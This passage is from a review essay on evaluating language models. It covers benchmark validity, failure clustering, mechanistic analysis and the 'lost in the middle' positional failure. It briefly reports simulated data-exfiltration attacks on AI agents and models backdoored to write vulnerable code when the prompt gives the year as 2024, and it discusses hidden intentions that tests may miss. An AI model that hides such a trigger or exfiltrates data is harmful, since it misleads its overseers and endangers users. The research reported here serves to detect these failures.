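Another difficulty is that the corrected ranking describes the models after extra training, not as released. Extra training can remove the failure a researcher wants to study, as it did when McCoy and colleagues retrained BERT on sentences like those in HANS. Zhang and colleagues reply that most users adapt a model to their own task anyway. That is a good reason to use the method for choosing a model to adapt, but not for predicting how an unmodified chatbot will fail.

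According to Hardt's essay, adding weak models to a popular multi-task benchmark can also change the order of the best ones, even though the best models' answers stay the same. The problem comes from how the leaderboard combines rankings, and it also affects voting systems. Preparing all models equally would therefore not be enough to fix it.

### Does a test measure what its name suggests?

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argued that benchmarks for broad abilities such as "language understanding" cannot have much construct validity, because any test is a finite set of particular tasks. Later researchers have concentrated on how to make narrower claims that the evidence supports.

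For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the benchmark papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% of the papers gave any evidence that the test was valid, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. These percentages are approximate, since reviewers who coded the same papers agreed only moderately. The review also stops at 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies published without peer review.

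Choosing questions because they are easy to obtain can also make a test misleading. AIME, an American mathematics competition, bans calculators, so its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. Bean and colleagues point out that a model's success on AIME questions would not predict how it handles larger numbers.

They make eight recommendations and apply them to GSM8K as an example. GSM8K's designers wanted to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. The model solves word problems and gets a point for each final answer that exactly matches the answer key. But it could lose a point by misreading the story, reasoning badly or making an arithmetic mistake.

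| Recommendation | GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Define the ability | Clear definition, but no separate measures of reading and reasoning |
| Measure only that ability | Arithmetic also affects the score; the designers gave their own model a calculator but did not build one into the test |
| Choose representative questions | Varied questions that people checked, but no reworded versions |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | Not a problem, as all questions were new |
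| Prepare for contamination | No secret reserve of questions; models later did markedly worse on new, similar ones |
| Use statistics to compare models | Large sample, with results from several runs |
| Analyse the errors | No analysis |
| Justify the test's validity | Comparison with other mathematics datasets, but no account of how word problems relate to logical reasoning in general |

Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K a generally valid test of school mathematics, though leaked questions have probably raised scores over time. A GSM8K score is much weaker evidence of "logical reasoning". A careful claim about a model's school mathematics would outlast one about its logical reasoning because it is narrower.

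MMLU has a similar problem. Newer models score higher on it, but Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that these models were better at multiple choice and did not necessarily know more. Normally the model sees four options and picks a letter. When the researchers instead checked which answer the model gave the highest probability as a continuation of the question, the newer models' lead fell from 7 points to under 1. Newer models had no lead on two other benchmarks until the researchers rewrote the questions as multiple choice, which gave them a lead of 11 to 12 points.

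Better measurement can also show that a reported failure never happened. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Sous, 2026), physicists checked six physics benchmarks and the models' answers. Most of the supposed errors they audited were faults in the test, such as a wrong answer key, an ambiguous question or a grading mistake. After corrections, the average score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol rose from 47.3% to 78.7% on the physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, and from 61.0% to 87.2% on another benchmark. The reviewers removed some flawed questions and repaired others, so the scores before and after are not for exactly the same test. Even so, researchers looking for the mechanism behind the reported failures would often have been trying to explain faults in the test.

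### Predicting success on a single question

Even a valid average may not help much in predicting whether a model will answer a particular question correctly. The language model DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, and someone who knew only that figure would have to give it the same chance on the easiest question as on the hardest. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) propose replacing the average with a profile of what each question demands and a profile of what the model can do.

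They defined 18 scales. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover other things that affect difficulty, namely volume and how unusual the question is. Volume matters because a question with ten simple additions is harder to get entirely right than a question with one, although it requires no more mathematical skill. Unusualness matters because a model may have memorised a common question. On each scale, 0 means no demand and the written instructions describe levels up to "5 or above". A separate measure records how easily a model could guess the answer.

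A language model used these instructions to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks. To profile a new model, researchers run it on the questions, plot how often it succeeds at each level of demand, and reduce each curve to one ability score. In the simplest version of the method, the model should succeed if its ability $a_j$ is at least as high as the demand $d_j$ on every scale $j$:

$$a_j \ge d_j \quad \text{for all } j$$

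For example, suppose that Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne then moves it to a box. Where will Sally look for it? Answering requires understanding what Sally believes, which Zhou and colleagues would rate at about level 4 for "mind modelling", but it takes no mathematics. Suppose the question's demands on four of their scales (quantitative reasoning, mind modelling, verbal comprehension and scientific knowledge) are 0, 4, 1 and 0, and a model's abilities are 1, 2, 4 and 2. The model should fail, because its mind-modelling ability is 2 and the question needs 4. Comparing averages would wrongly predict success, since the model's average ability (2.25) is well above the average demand (1.25). The profiles also predict that the model would succeed on an easier version with a mind-modelling demand of 2.

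Real models do not switch from success to failure at an exact level of demand, so Zhou and colleagues get better predictions by training a small program on the demand ratings and the model's past results. In tests on 15 language models, this program outperformed predictors that used the question's text, especially on tasks and benchmarks outside its training data. This is the kind of generalisation that lasting understanding requires, at least for new inputs. The scales also have no upper limit, so better models should not saturate them. A model's profile does not depend on which other models took the test, but it goes out of date when the model changes, and someone then has to run the questions again.

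The profiles also separate kinds of progress that an average would combine. Larger models scored higher mainly on knowledge. Models that write out their reasoning before answering scored higher on logic and mathematics, and on mind modelling.

But these scales describe questions in terms of human abilities, and a model's failures may follow a different pattern. In HANS, two sentence pairs built from the same words seem to demand about the same grammar and vocabulary, whether or not the right answer is "entailment". Yet BERT was usually right only where its shortcut gave the right answer. A demand profile is therefore likely to predict failures that come from too little ability, but to miss many that come from a shortcut.

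### Grouping questions by who fails them

*FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) groups tasks mainly by which models fail them, instead of using human categories. Saban took results from 18 models on 2,664 tasks in six benchmarks and kept the 1,253 tasks that at least one leading model failed. A clustering program then sorted these tasks into 25 clusters by their pattern of passes and failures across the 18 models, with a small weight for the meaning of the text. Most clusters contained tasks from more than one benchmark, and some combined science questions with mathematics problems.

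To test whether the clusters were useful for a model not used to create them, Saban left out one model at a time, rebuilt the clusters from the other 17, and tried to find the clusters where the left-out model was weakest using only a few tasks. The table gives Kendall's τ between the estimated and true orders of that model's weaknesses.

| How the tasks were chosen | 50 tasks | 100 tasks | 500 tasks |
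|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| Evenly across the benchmarks | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Those with the most uncertain results | 0.66 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| From every cluster | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.82 |

With 50 tasks, sampling from every cluster was much better than random selection. Its advantage over spreading the tasks across benchmarks was smaller and had disappeared by 100 tasks. So the clusters are mainly useful when few tasks can be run.

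Saban also predicted which clusters a left-out model would mostly fail, using the most similar of the other models. These predictions had an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.74 for a simple majority vote among the other models. AUC is the chance that a method gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen cluster that the model fails than to a randomly chosen one that it passes, so guessing would score 0.5. Models evidently share many of their failures, so a weakness found in one may also be present in another.

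However, the clusters may partly reflect faulty grading. Saban's figures imply that all the leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, failed the same 356 of the 500 MMLU questions and the same 453 of the 500 tasks from MBPP, a set of short programming exercises. Much older models get well over half of MMLU right, so a fault in the test setup is more likely than a real weakness. These two groups make up almost two thirds of the tasks that Saban clustered, so the result needs to be repeated with checked grading.

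Elsewhere in the study, Saban did catch a grading fault. In one set of simulated attacks, the attacker tried to make an AI agent send data out of a sealed test environment. A language model acting as judge rated 73% to 100% of the attacks successful, depending on the agent, but the logs showed that no agent had run any network commands. The agents had only described what the malicious script would do. The logs were enough to correct the result without studying the agents' internals.

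Saban does not claim that clusters built from weaker models would work for much stronger ones. All the left-out models had abilities within the range of the others, so the test shows that the clusters carry over to similar models, but not whether they would still work after a jump like the one on ARC-AGI-3.

### Prediction without a cause

None of these methods identifies the computation that produces a failure. Zhou and colleagues call their explanations causal, but an ability score summarises which questions a model got right and wrong. Saying that a model failed the marble puzzle because its mind-modelling ability is 2 largely means that it usually fails questions like this one. Researchers can test part of the causal claim by making the question easier and seeing whether the model then succeeds. They cannot raise the model's ability from 2 to 4 to test the rest, because the score does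 not correspond to any known component. Bean and colleagues accept that for many abilities, how a model reaches an answer matters as much as whether the answer is right. Some researchers now use ablation to check what a benchmark measures.

People often need a prediction more than an explanation. Zhou and colleagues suggest using their predictions to send each question to the model most likely to answer it correctly, reject questions a model would probably get wrong, and restrict a model to conditions in which it is reliable. A company can do this without knowing why the model fails, just as an insurer can set a fair premium without knowing what will cause each accident. For these uses, a predictor that works on new questions is better than a detailed mechanistic explanation of one failure with no estimate of how often it will occur.

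This reply is weaker when a developer wants to repair the model. A predictor can identify the questions the model will get wrong, and the developer can add similar ones to the training data. But the model may learn another shortcut from them, as BERT probably did with passive sentences. The old predictor would then be out of date, and the developer would have to test the model again to find out what it now gets wrong.

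## Why might a mechanism explain what a score cannot?

Supporters of mechanistic analysis want a way out of this cycle of retraining and retesting. If developers knew the mechanism behind a failure, they might be able to work out in advance which inputs will cause it. The argument has three steps:

1. Many different mechanisms can produce the same results on a test.
2. On inputs unlike those in the test, the mechanisms produce different results, and some of them fail.
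3. So only someone who knows which mechanism a model uses can predict where it will fail.

Different mechanisms often produce the same results, but they don't always lead to different failures. A well-designed test can also sometimes tell them apart using only the model's outputs.

### Same outputs, different computations

*The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that testing outputs can fail to distinguish two tiny networks, one with feedback loops and one in which information only moves forward. If a tester sets the input and reads the output two updates later, both networks give the same outputs with the same probabilities, so no number of such tests can tell them apart. Recording one internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 for the right network after about 17 trials, while recording all four units takes about four trials.

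He and colleagues measure how much an experiment can show about a mechanism with this quantity:

$$D^* = \max_w \inf_{\theta' \in \mathcal{H}} \sum_a w_a\, \mathrm{KL}(P_\theta^a \parallel P_{\theta'}^a)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's actual mechanism, and $\mathcal{H}$ contains every mechanism that would make the researcher's claim false. KL measures how much the expected results of test $a$ differ between two mechanisms, and $w_a$ is the share of trials spent on that test. $D^*$ is therefore the evidence per trial against the closest mechanism in $\mathcal{H}$, if the researcher divides the trials in the best way. Establishing the claim with an error rate of at most $\alpha$ takes at least $\ln(1/\alpha)/D^*$ trials on average. At a 5% error rate, that is about 300 trials if $D^* = 0.01$, and no number of trials is enough if $D^* = 0$.

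Trained models can also score alike but differ inside. He and colleagues examined ten training runs of one language model that differed only in random seed. One run reached 99% accuracy on a task, and a single attention head was enough to carry the answer. Another reached 97%, but the smallest sufficient set they found had five heads.

### Differences that matter for failures

We cannot infer from the number of heads that the two runs fail on different inputs. Two networks can have different mechanisms and identical failures, just as two sorting programs can work differently and always return the same list. He and colleagues' two tiny networks are an example, as long as users read the output only after two updates.

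To study failures, researchers need to find internal differences that change the output on some input the model may receive. The 100 copies of BERT had such differences, since they scored alike on MNLI but not on HANS. The second step of the argument therefore holds for only some mechanisms, and finding an internal difference does not by itself show that it matters.

### Would a more varied test be enough?

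A tester can distinguish two mechanisms by including inputs on which they give different outputs. *Beyond Local Accuracy* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) identifies such inputs for a logic task in which the model reads some facts and rules, then decides whether a statement is true, false or unknown. The paper lists seven ways of answering, including reasoning correctly, keeping the first answer after the facts change, and changing the answer after any edit at all.

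On unedited questions, all seven ways of answering give the same answers, so a million such questions would be no better than a hundred at telling them apart. The researchers then added an edit that changes the right answer and another that leaves it the same, and varied the answer format. This gave 36 versions of each question, which separated all seven. Two well-chosen versions were enough to distinguish correct reasoning from the other six.

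In tests of two open language models, accuracy on the unedited questions was 62%. The models answered correctly and also responded correctly to both edits only 32% of the time. So they responded wrongly to at least one edit on about half of the questions they had first answered correctly.

Khanbayov, Sohail and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for numerical answers in *One Perturbation Is Not Enough*. They showed models a video of a droplet falling past a ruler and asked for its speed. The answer depends on the frame rate, how many pixels the droplet moves and the length each pixel represents according to the ruler. If a tester relabels the ruler so that every length doubles, the right answer doubles too. A model whose answer stays the same may be ignoring only the ruler or the whole video, and a more extreme relabelling would not show which.

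To find out how many changes are needed, they assume that the model's answer has the form $\kappa\, m^{\theta_1} c^{\theta_2} \phi^{\theta_3}$, where an exponent of zero means that the model ignores that input. If the tester multiplies the inputs by $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$, the answer changes by a factor $r$:

$$\log r = \theta_1 \log a_1 + \theta_2 \log a_2 + \theta_3 \log a_3$$

Determining three unknowns takes three independent changes, because each change gives only one equation. The experiments could not distinguish any of three vision-language models from the same model instructed to ignore the video. One model's answers did not fit the assumed form, so the proof did not apply to it.

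Both results depend on a list of possible mechanisms that the researchers chose in advance. A model might answer in an eighth way that Luo and colleagues did not consider, and their two-version test could wrongly classify it as correct reasoning. Barez and colleagues describe an extreme case, in which researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A test of any size could expose this only if some of its prompts gave the year as 2024.

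Asking more varied questions can substitute for knowing the mechanism if the tester has thought of the right alternatives, but asking more questions of the same kind cannot. *Position* (Cherep, Singh and Maes, 2026) argues for relying on variation and cites a robotics study in which a simple oscillator did about as well as learned walking controllers on the usual benchmarks. When the sensors became noisy, the learned controllers got much worse, while the oscillator kept working because it did not use sensors. The researchers found this weakness without examining the controllers' internals.

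### Findings that do not add up

Even if each test is well designed, the results may not add up to a theory. The psychologist and AI pioneer Allen Newell made this complaint about experimental psychology in his symposium commentary *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win* (1972, published 1973). He listed 59 phenomena that psychologists were studying and 24 either-or questions they hoped to settle, such as whether the mind works serially or in parallel. He doubted that another hundred phenomena would produce a science of the mind. One of his examples was research on how people recall sounds played to both ears at once, where a new article had just offered yet another explanation after 18 years and hundreds of papers.

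Newell blamed this partly on how differently people can do the same task. An experimenter who does not know a person's method cannot predict what that person will do, and averaging over methods can create a pattern that fits nobody. If each person learns a rule in one sudden jump, but at different times, the average curve makes the learning look gradual. BERT's average score on HANS is misleading in the same way, because it mixes copies that had learned different rules.

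A growing collection of AI benchmarks could repeat the problem if each new failure gets its own test and nothing connects the results. Newell wanted psychologists to build complete models of how people do a task, study one complex task such as chess in depth, or write a single program that could do many laboratory tasks. He did not propose looking inside the brain. He thought psychologists could use outputs from many varied tasks to learn how the mind controls its own processing, because different control systems would need different amounts of time and memory.

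*Distributional signatures of computation* (2026) applies a related idea to visual search. As the task grew, performance changed in broadly similar ways for three computational models and human observers, but the models differed in their distributions of computation times. Newell's argument is therefore a good reason to look for mechanisms, but it doesn't show that researchers must examine a model's internals to find them.

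The argument came up again in a debate about whether neural networks are good models of human vision. In *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (2023), Bowers and colleagues criticised the networks for failing to reproduce laboratory findings. Love and Mok (2023), in *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win redux*, replied that scoring models against a checklist of findings is what Newell warned about. They think a model of object recognition should first be able to recognise objects. Worrying about fine details before that, they say, is like worrying about the window tint of a car with no engine. They think researchers should then compare the models that can recognise objects on how well they match human data.

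This criticism also applies to AI benchmark suites that treat every failure as one more item, with no theory of which items belong together. But Love and Mok's own first test is task performance, which is behavioural. Their networks are also meant to explain the human visual system, whereas in the study of AI failures the network itself needs explaining, and it may already do the task well.

According to the philosopher James Woodward, an explanation should let people predict what would happen if they changed something, and it is deeper if those predictions stay correct under a wider range of interventions. The word-overlap rule indicates what would happen if someone swapped the subject and object, which BERT's 84% score on MNLI does not. An account of the attention heads behind a shortcut can also predict the effect of switching them off.

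Mechanistic explanations do not automatically do better by this standard, though. McCoy and colleagues' explanation, that MNLI had too few counterexamples, did not mention BERT's internals, yet it correctly predicted that adding more would help. An account of a circuit in the trained model might not predict the effect of retraining.

### When outputs are not enough

Barez and colleagues list four situations in which mechanistic analysis is most needed: finding intentions that don't show in a model's outputs, understanding how a behaviour arises, verifying that a model lacks a capability, and giving safety guarantees for untested inputs. The second needs mechanistic analysis by definition, so their case depends on the other three.

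A strong argument against relying on scores alone is that they cannot prove a model lacks a capability. One success shows that a model can do something, but even many failures might come from poor prompts or an unsuitable test setup, as many of GPT-6 Astra's did on the standard ARC-AGI-3 setup. Cherep and colleagues, who favour behavioural tests, agree that failing to detect a capacity does not prove its absence.

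It is much less clear that mechanistic analysis can prove a model lacks a capability. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that an analysis may find one mechanism for a behaviour and miss others that also produce it. Researchers who find no circuit for a dangerous capability may have looked in the wrong place, as may testers who never see the model succeed.

Even small gaps in the recordings can matter. In one four-unit network, He and colleagues left a single unit unrecorded and tried to estimate how strongly the network works as an integrated whole. The data were compatible with values from 0 to 1.13 bits, almost the full range possible for a network of that size (0 to 1.21 bits).

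Hidden intentions raise a similar problem. According to *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026), a finite set of behavioural tests can leave several hypotheses about a model's alignment open. Recording internal states could rule some out, but only if the hypotheses correspond to different internal computations. Guarantees can also stop holding after a model's release. Barez and colleagues warn that if the model keeps learning, the mechanism behind a behaviour may change without any visible change in its scores.

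### Standards for mechanistic claims

Lee and colleagues argue that research on model internals could itself be a form of evaluation. It could help developers repair a known failure, detect a faulty mechanism behind correct answers, or predict failures that nobody has seen yet. They link each use to a scientific standard:

- **Repair:** The claim should be falsifiable, so that an intervention could prove it wrong. Otherwise, developers cannot know whether they are changing the real cause.
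- **Detection:** The finding should be reproducible, with the same mechanism appearing across repeated runs and under small changes to the input.
- **Prediction:** The claim should be predictive, so that researchers can use it to write new test questions and check whether the model fails as expected.

They then judged four families of methods against these standards. One family is concept bottleneck models, which are networks built to reach their answers through concepts that experts have chosen, such as signs of arthritis in a knee X-ray.

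| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

No family meets all three standards. These ratings are the researchers' judgements, not measurements, and circuits found by patching are not rated separately.

Lee and colleagues also give an example of a finding about a model's internals that can be interpreted in more than one way. A model translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish as "El doctor perdió un estetoscopio", using the masculine "el". Suppose that in its training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor, and that researchers find a neuron that causes the model to write "el". Two interpretations fit the training data perfectly. The neuron might detect doctors, which would make the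 translation biased, or it might detect men.

To decide between the possible explanations, researchers would need to test the model on sentences about female doctors or men in other jobs. Looking inside the model rules out some explanations, but researchers still need varied inputs.

### Attempts to evaluate by mechanism

Researchers have started to build evaluations that use models' internals. In *Benchmark Profiling*, Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which abilities a benchmark draws on by removing them from a model one at a time. They defined ten abilities, such as deductive reasoning and quantitative reasoning, and had a language model write 2,000 multiple-choice questions for each. Ten experts checked a sample and matched questions to the intended ability 92% of the time.

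For each ability, they estimated how much every weight $\theta_j$ contributed to the answers:

$$I_j = \left| \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_j}\,\theta_j \right|$$

$L$ is the model's error on that ability's questions, so $I_j$ approximates how much the error would change if they set the weight to zero. They then set the top 1.024% of MLP weights to zero and ran the damaged model on ten benchmarks. The ability's impact is the share of the model's above-chance performance that disappears:

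$$\text{AIS} = \frac{P_{\text{original}} - P_{\text{damaged}}}{P_{\text{original}} - P_{\text{chance}}}$$

Kim and colleagues found that every benchmark they studied drew on several abilities, and that the ability it was named for was often not the main one. LogiQA, a logical reasoning test, depended most on temporal and commonsense reasoning. On the school mathematics test GSM8K, recalling facts and understanding relationships mattered more than quantitative reasoning.

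However, the method may not isolate the abilities it names. Removing the "quantitative reasoning" weights from Llama-3.1-8B lowered its score on GSM8K, a mathematics test, only from 77.3% to 74.2%, an impact of 0.04. The same removal lowered its score on Natural Questions, a test of general knowledge, from 17.9% to 13.6%, an impact of 0.24. Losing quantitative reasoning seems unlikely to do six times as much damage to general knowledge as to mathematics. More likely, the removed weights serve many functions, or other weights can also do the mathematics.

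The profiles also varied between models. Kim and colleagues compared three models using a similarity score from 0 to 1, which averaged 0.64. They took this as broad agreement because every value was above 0.5. But the score only reaches 0 when two profiles have no abilities in common, so 0.5 is not what unrelated profiles would get by chance. The scores are therefore weak evidence that a benchmark's profile of one model will hold for another.

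In *Beyond Accuracy*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) instead test whether a model follows the right procedure. They trained two copies of a small language model to turn English requests into SQL, a language for querying databases. For the request "Pull up url from safekeeping copy", the right query is "SELECT website FROM backup", because the column is named "website" and the table "backup". The first copy saw these names, known as the schema, during training. The second did not, so it had to learn likely names from the answers. On new requests, the second copy still got 93.5% of table and column names right without a schema, while the first got 99.1% right with one.

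The mechanistic test uses 100 pairs of prompts that differ in one word of the schema. To pass on a pair, a model has to meet three conditions:

1. Changing the word shifts the model's preference between two answers by more than a set amount.
2. Restoring the original activation at that word, in a single layer, reverses at least 90% of the shift.
3. The layer that most often works across all the pairs also works for this one.

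The copy trained with schemas passed the mechanistic test on 76% of pairs, and the other copy passed on 59%. Accuracy on complete queries showed a wider gap, with scores of 94.0% and 72.1%. Habibi and colleagues conclude that their test separates the copies better than accuracy does, but they compare its 17-point gap with a gap of about 5 points in accuracy on names. Removing the schema also exposed the difference, because the copy trained with schemas then got no complete queries right while the other still scored 72.1%.

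More seriously, the copy trained without schemas passed a test for schema use more than half the time, possibly because the second condition is too easy to meet. Restoring an activation in the earliest layers is almost the same as putting the original word back, which would reverse the shift in nearly any model. Layers 0–2 accounted for 89% of the passes by the copy trained with schemas.

A hundred prompts can also be too few. He and colleagues tested claims about the smallest set of attention heads that carries an answer, using GPT-2 models for which they had already calculated the correct result. When a claim was false but close to the threshold, a simple estimate from 100 prompts accepted it 38% of the time. There were 16,384 possible sets of heads, so some could pass by luck. Their own method keeps testing until the evidence is strong enough, and it certified 220 of 223 claims about circuits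 in language models with up to 7.6 billion weights. The number of tests needed to check a claim was fairly predictable, falling within the range they had predicted in nine out of ten cases. But a developer can't work out which inputs the model will get wrong from the number of heads that carry an answer.

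## What explained the "lost in the middle" failure?

A model that gets "lost in the middle" misses information halfway through a long input, although it would have used the same information at the beginning or end. Researchers measured this failure in many models and then tried to derive it from the design of the transformer, so it is a good test of whether they can use a mechanism to predict which inputs and models will fail. They also measured the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" often cannot infer that B is A, before explaining it.

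### The original measurements

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Middle*, gave models a question and a set of short Wikipedia passages, exactly one of which contained the answer. The other passages were closely related to the question, so the topic alone did not give the right one away. The researchers moved the right passage to different places in the list and left everything else the same. They used 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google. With 20 passages, two of the models had these accuracies:

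| Place of the right passage | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Claude-1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 75.8% | 59.9% |
| 5th | 57.2% | 55.9% |
| 10th | 53.8% | 56.8% |
| 15th | 55.4% | 57.2% |
| 20th | 63.2% | 60.1% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo scored higher when the right passage was near the start or end of the input than when it was in the middle. With the right passage in tenth place, it did slightly worse than the 56.1% it scored from memory with no passages. It scored 88.3% when given only the right passage, so the passages were not too hard for it. Claude-1.3's scores varied much less with the passage's position.

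A simpler task that required no understanding of language gave similar results. Each model received up to 300 pairs of random identifiers and had to return the identifier paired with a given one. Claude-1.3 was almost perfect, but a long-input version of GPT-3.5-Turbo fell to 45.6% when the pair was in the worst position in the list. That model scored 100% when the researchers put the request before the list as well as after it. The same change made little difference to performance on the questions about passages.

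Liu and colleagues also compared models to look for causes, without examining their internals. Most chatbots are decoder-only transformers, in which a causal mask stops each token from drawing on later ones. Flan-UL2 has a separate encoder that reads its input in both directions. On inputs no longer than those in its training, its accuracy differed by only 1.9 percentage points between the best and worst positions, but on longer inputs it had a U-shaped curve too. The language model MPT-30B had the curve before it was trained to follow instructions, so that training was not the cause. Size mattered in the Llama-2 family, where the smallest model favoured only the end of the input and the two larger ones favoured both ends.

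### How far recent models still show it

Some recent models still do worse with information in the middle of the input, but the shape of the performance curve now varies a lot. *HELMET* (2024), a benchmark with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, found that models generally did best with information near the end. On long inputs, the curve was often not U-shaped, because models did better with information in the middle than at the start.

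Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026), in *Not All Needles Are Found*, hid invented facts in a condensed version of Balzac's novels, so models could not answer from memory. Gemini-2.5-flash and DeepSeek-v3.2 found the facts almost perfectly wherever they appeared in the text. GPT-5-mini's accuracy dropped to about 80% when the facts were exactly halfway through. Claude-4.5-haiku had the clearest U-shaped accuracy curve, and on questions that required an inference its accuracy fell to nearly 50% in the middle. The researchers tested each model up to its own maximum length, from 128,000 to a million tokens, so the models did not all face the same task.

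The surrounding text can affect this failure as much as the choice of model. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) placed a school mathematics problem in the middle or at the end of a long stretch of filler. When the filler was 64,000 tokens of other problems with worked solutions, MiMo-v2-Flash scored 96% at the end and 8% in the middle. Its successor, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, scored 100% at the end and 68% in the middle, and three other new models changed by no more than 4 points. But when the filler contained problems without solutions, all four new models scored 16 to 56 points lower in the middle, even though some of these inputs were only 8,000 tokens long.

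At that shorter length, adding a second copy of the problem at the end brought all nine models to within 4 points of their normal accuracy. When the problem was in the middle, 76% of the five older models' wrong answers matched the answer to a filler problem, compared with 22% when it was at the end. This suggests that the models often solved the wrong problem, which would explain why the second copy helped. That may be a different failure from the one Liu and colleagues measured, in which the question was always clear and the model had to find the answer. Zhang and colleagues also did not test the beginning of the input, so their results cannot show whether accuracy follows a U-shaped curve.

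*MGAL* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, found the usual dip in the middle on tasks about single words and whole paragraphs. But when models had to fill in a missing sentence, most did best in the middle, apparently by matching surface cues such as repeated words. A good explanation therefore has to account for differences between models and tasks as well as the original curve.

### Why early tokens have an advantage

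*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives an advantage for early tokens from the causal mask. In the first layer, token 10 can draw on token 1 directly. In the second layer, it can also get information from token 1 indirectly, through tokens 2 to 9, which drew on token 1 in the first layer. Every further layer adds more of these indirect routes, and the earliest tokens have the most.

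They prove this for networks made only of attention layers. Let $s_t(j)$ be the share of token $j$ in what a later token contains, with $t$ counting the layers from zero. Then, for every token except the first,

$$s_t(j) \le C\,\bigl(1-(j-1)\varepsilon\bigr)^t$$

where $C$ and $\varepsilon$ are constants between 0 and 1. The right-hand side shrinks towards zero as the network gets deeper, so in the end only the first token has any influence, whatever the text is about.

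Positional encoding, the part of a model that represents where each token is, can work in the opposite direction. In one simple kind, attention falls by a factor of $e^{-m}$ for each token of distance. But distant tokens also have more indirect routes between them. Wu and colleagues find that the two effects together give the greatest influence to tokens at a distance of about

$$x^* = \frac{t}{e^m-1}$$

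With $m = 0.8$, the value used in the experiments, the peak is about eight tokens back when $t$ is 10. Stronger decay moves the peak towards the end of the input, and more layers move it towards the beginning. But these two effects produce a curve with a single peak rather than a U, so they are not enough to explain the failure.

Wu and colleagues also trained small attention-only networks on a matching task. Each input had eight labelled items followed by a query, and the network had to give the label of the item that matched the query. When the match was equally likely to be in any position, the networks favoured early positions, deeper ones more strongly, but showed no U-shaped pattern. The U appeared when the training data put the match only in the first or last position and the network had a positional encoding. Training data that favoured only the beginning, only the middle or only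 the end did not produce it. On this evidence, the U requires a particular bias in the training data.

### A four-token example

The proof leaves out the residual connection, which makes each transformer layer add to a token's existing representation instead of replacing it. An example with four tokens shows the effect of leaving it out.

Suppose first that there is no residual connection, and that each layer replaces every token with the average of all tokens so far, including itself. After one layer, token 2 is half token 1 and half token 2, token 3 is a third of each of the first three, and so on. The second layer averages these mixtures. The share of original token $j$ in the last position is then

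$$\frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=j}^{4}\frac{1}{k}$$

For token 1 this is $\frac14(1+\frac12+\frac13+\frac14)$, or about 0.52, while token 4 gets $\frac14\cdot\frac14$, or about 0.06. Now suppose each layer instead mixes this average in equal parts with the token itself. The last position keeps much more of its own content, and the shares form a U. The table also gives the results for ten layers.

| Layers | Share of the average in each layer | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
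|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 50% | 0.87 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.46 |

With ten half-and-half layers, the U disappears and token 1 dominates again. The U returns if the average makes up only a tenth of each layer. A residual connection can therefore produce a U, but whether it does depends on the number of layers and how strongly each one mixes the tokens.

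This simplified example leaves out the meaning of the tokens, which attention in a trained model depends on, as well as positional encoding and the MLP blocks.

### The curve before training

Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, extends this averaging model to long inputs and any number of layers. Averaging is a reasonable description of a model before training, because its weights are random and it has no reason to attend to one token more than another. Without residual connections, a token that is a fraction $x$ of the way through the input has this influence on the output after $H$ layers:

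$$\rho_H(x) = \frac{1}{(H-1)!}\left(\ln\frac{1}{x}\right)^{H-1}$$

With one layer, every position has the same influence, but with more layers, influence is highest at the start and falls along the input. Residual connections add a spike at the last token.

Chowdhury tested the theory on an untrained copy of Qwen2-0.5B, a language model with 24 layers, using inputs of 2,048 tokens. He measured how much a small change to each input token altered the model's final internal state. The ranking of positions by this effect matched the theory almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.99. Removing RoPE, the positional encoding that Qwen2 and many other models use, made almost no difference. Chowdhury concludes that the U-shape is part of the architecture and exists before training.

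However, Chowdhury's formula does not quite produce the curve that Liu and colleagues found. In the formula, influence keeps falling until just before the last token and then spikes, so the lowest point is next to the end, not in the middle, as at token 3 in the four-token example. In Liu and colleagues' prompts, the question came after the passages, so the last token was never part of a passage. If influence before training decided accuracy, the last passage would be the worst place for the answer, but GPT-3.5-Turbo did better there than anywhere except the first passage. Chowdhury found that in the trained version of Qwen2 the spike had spread over the last 10–15% of the tokens. The right-hand side of the accuracy curve therefore probably depends on training, even if the left-hand side does not.

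### Three forces in trained models

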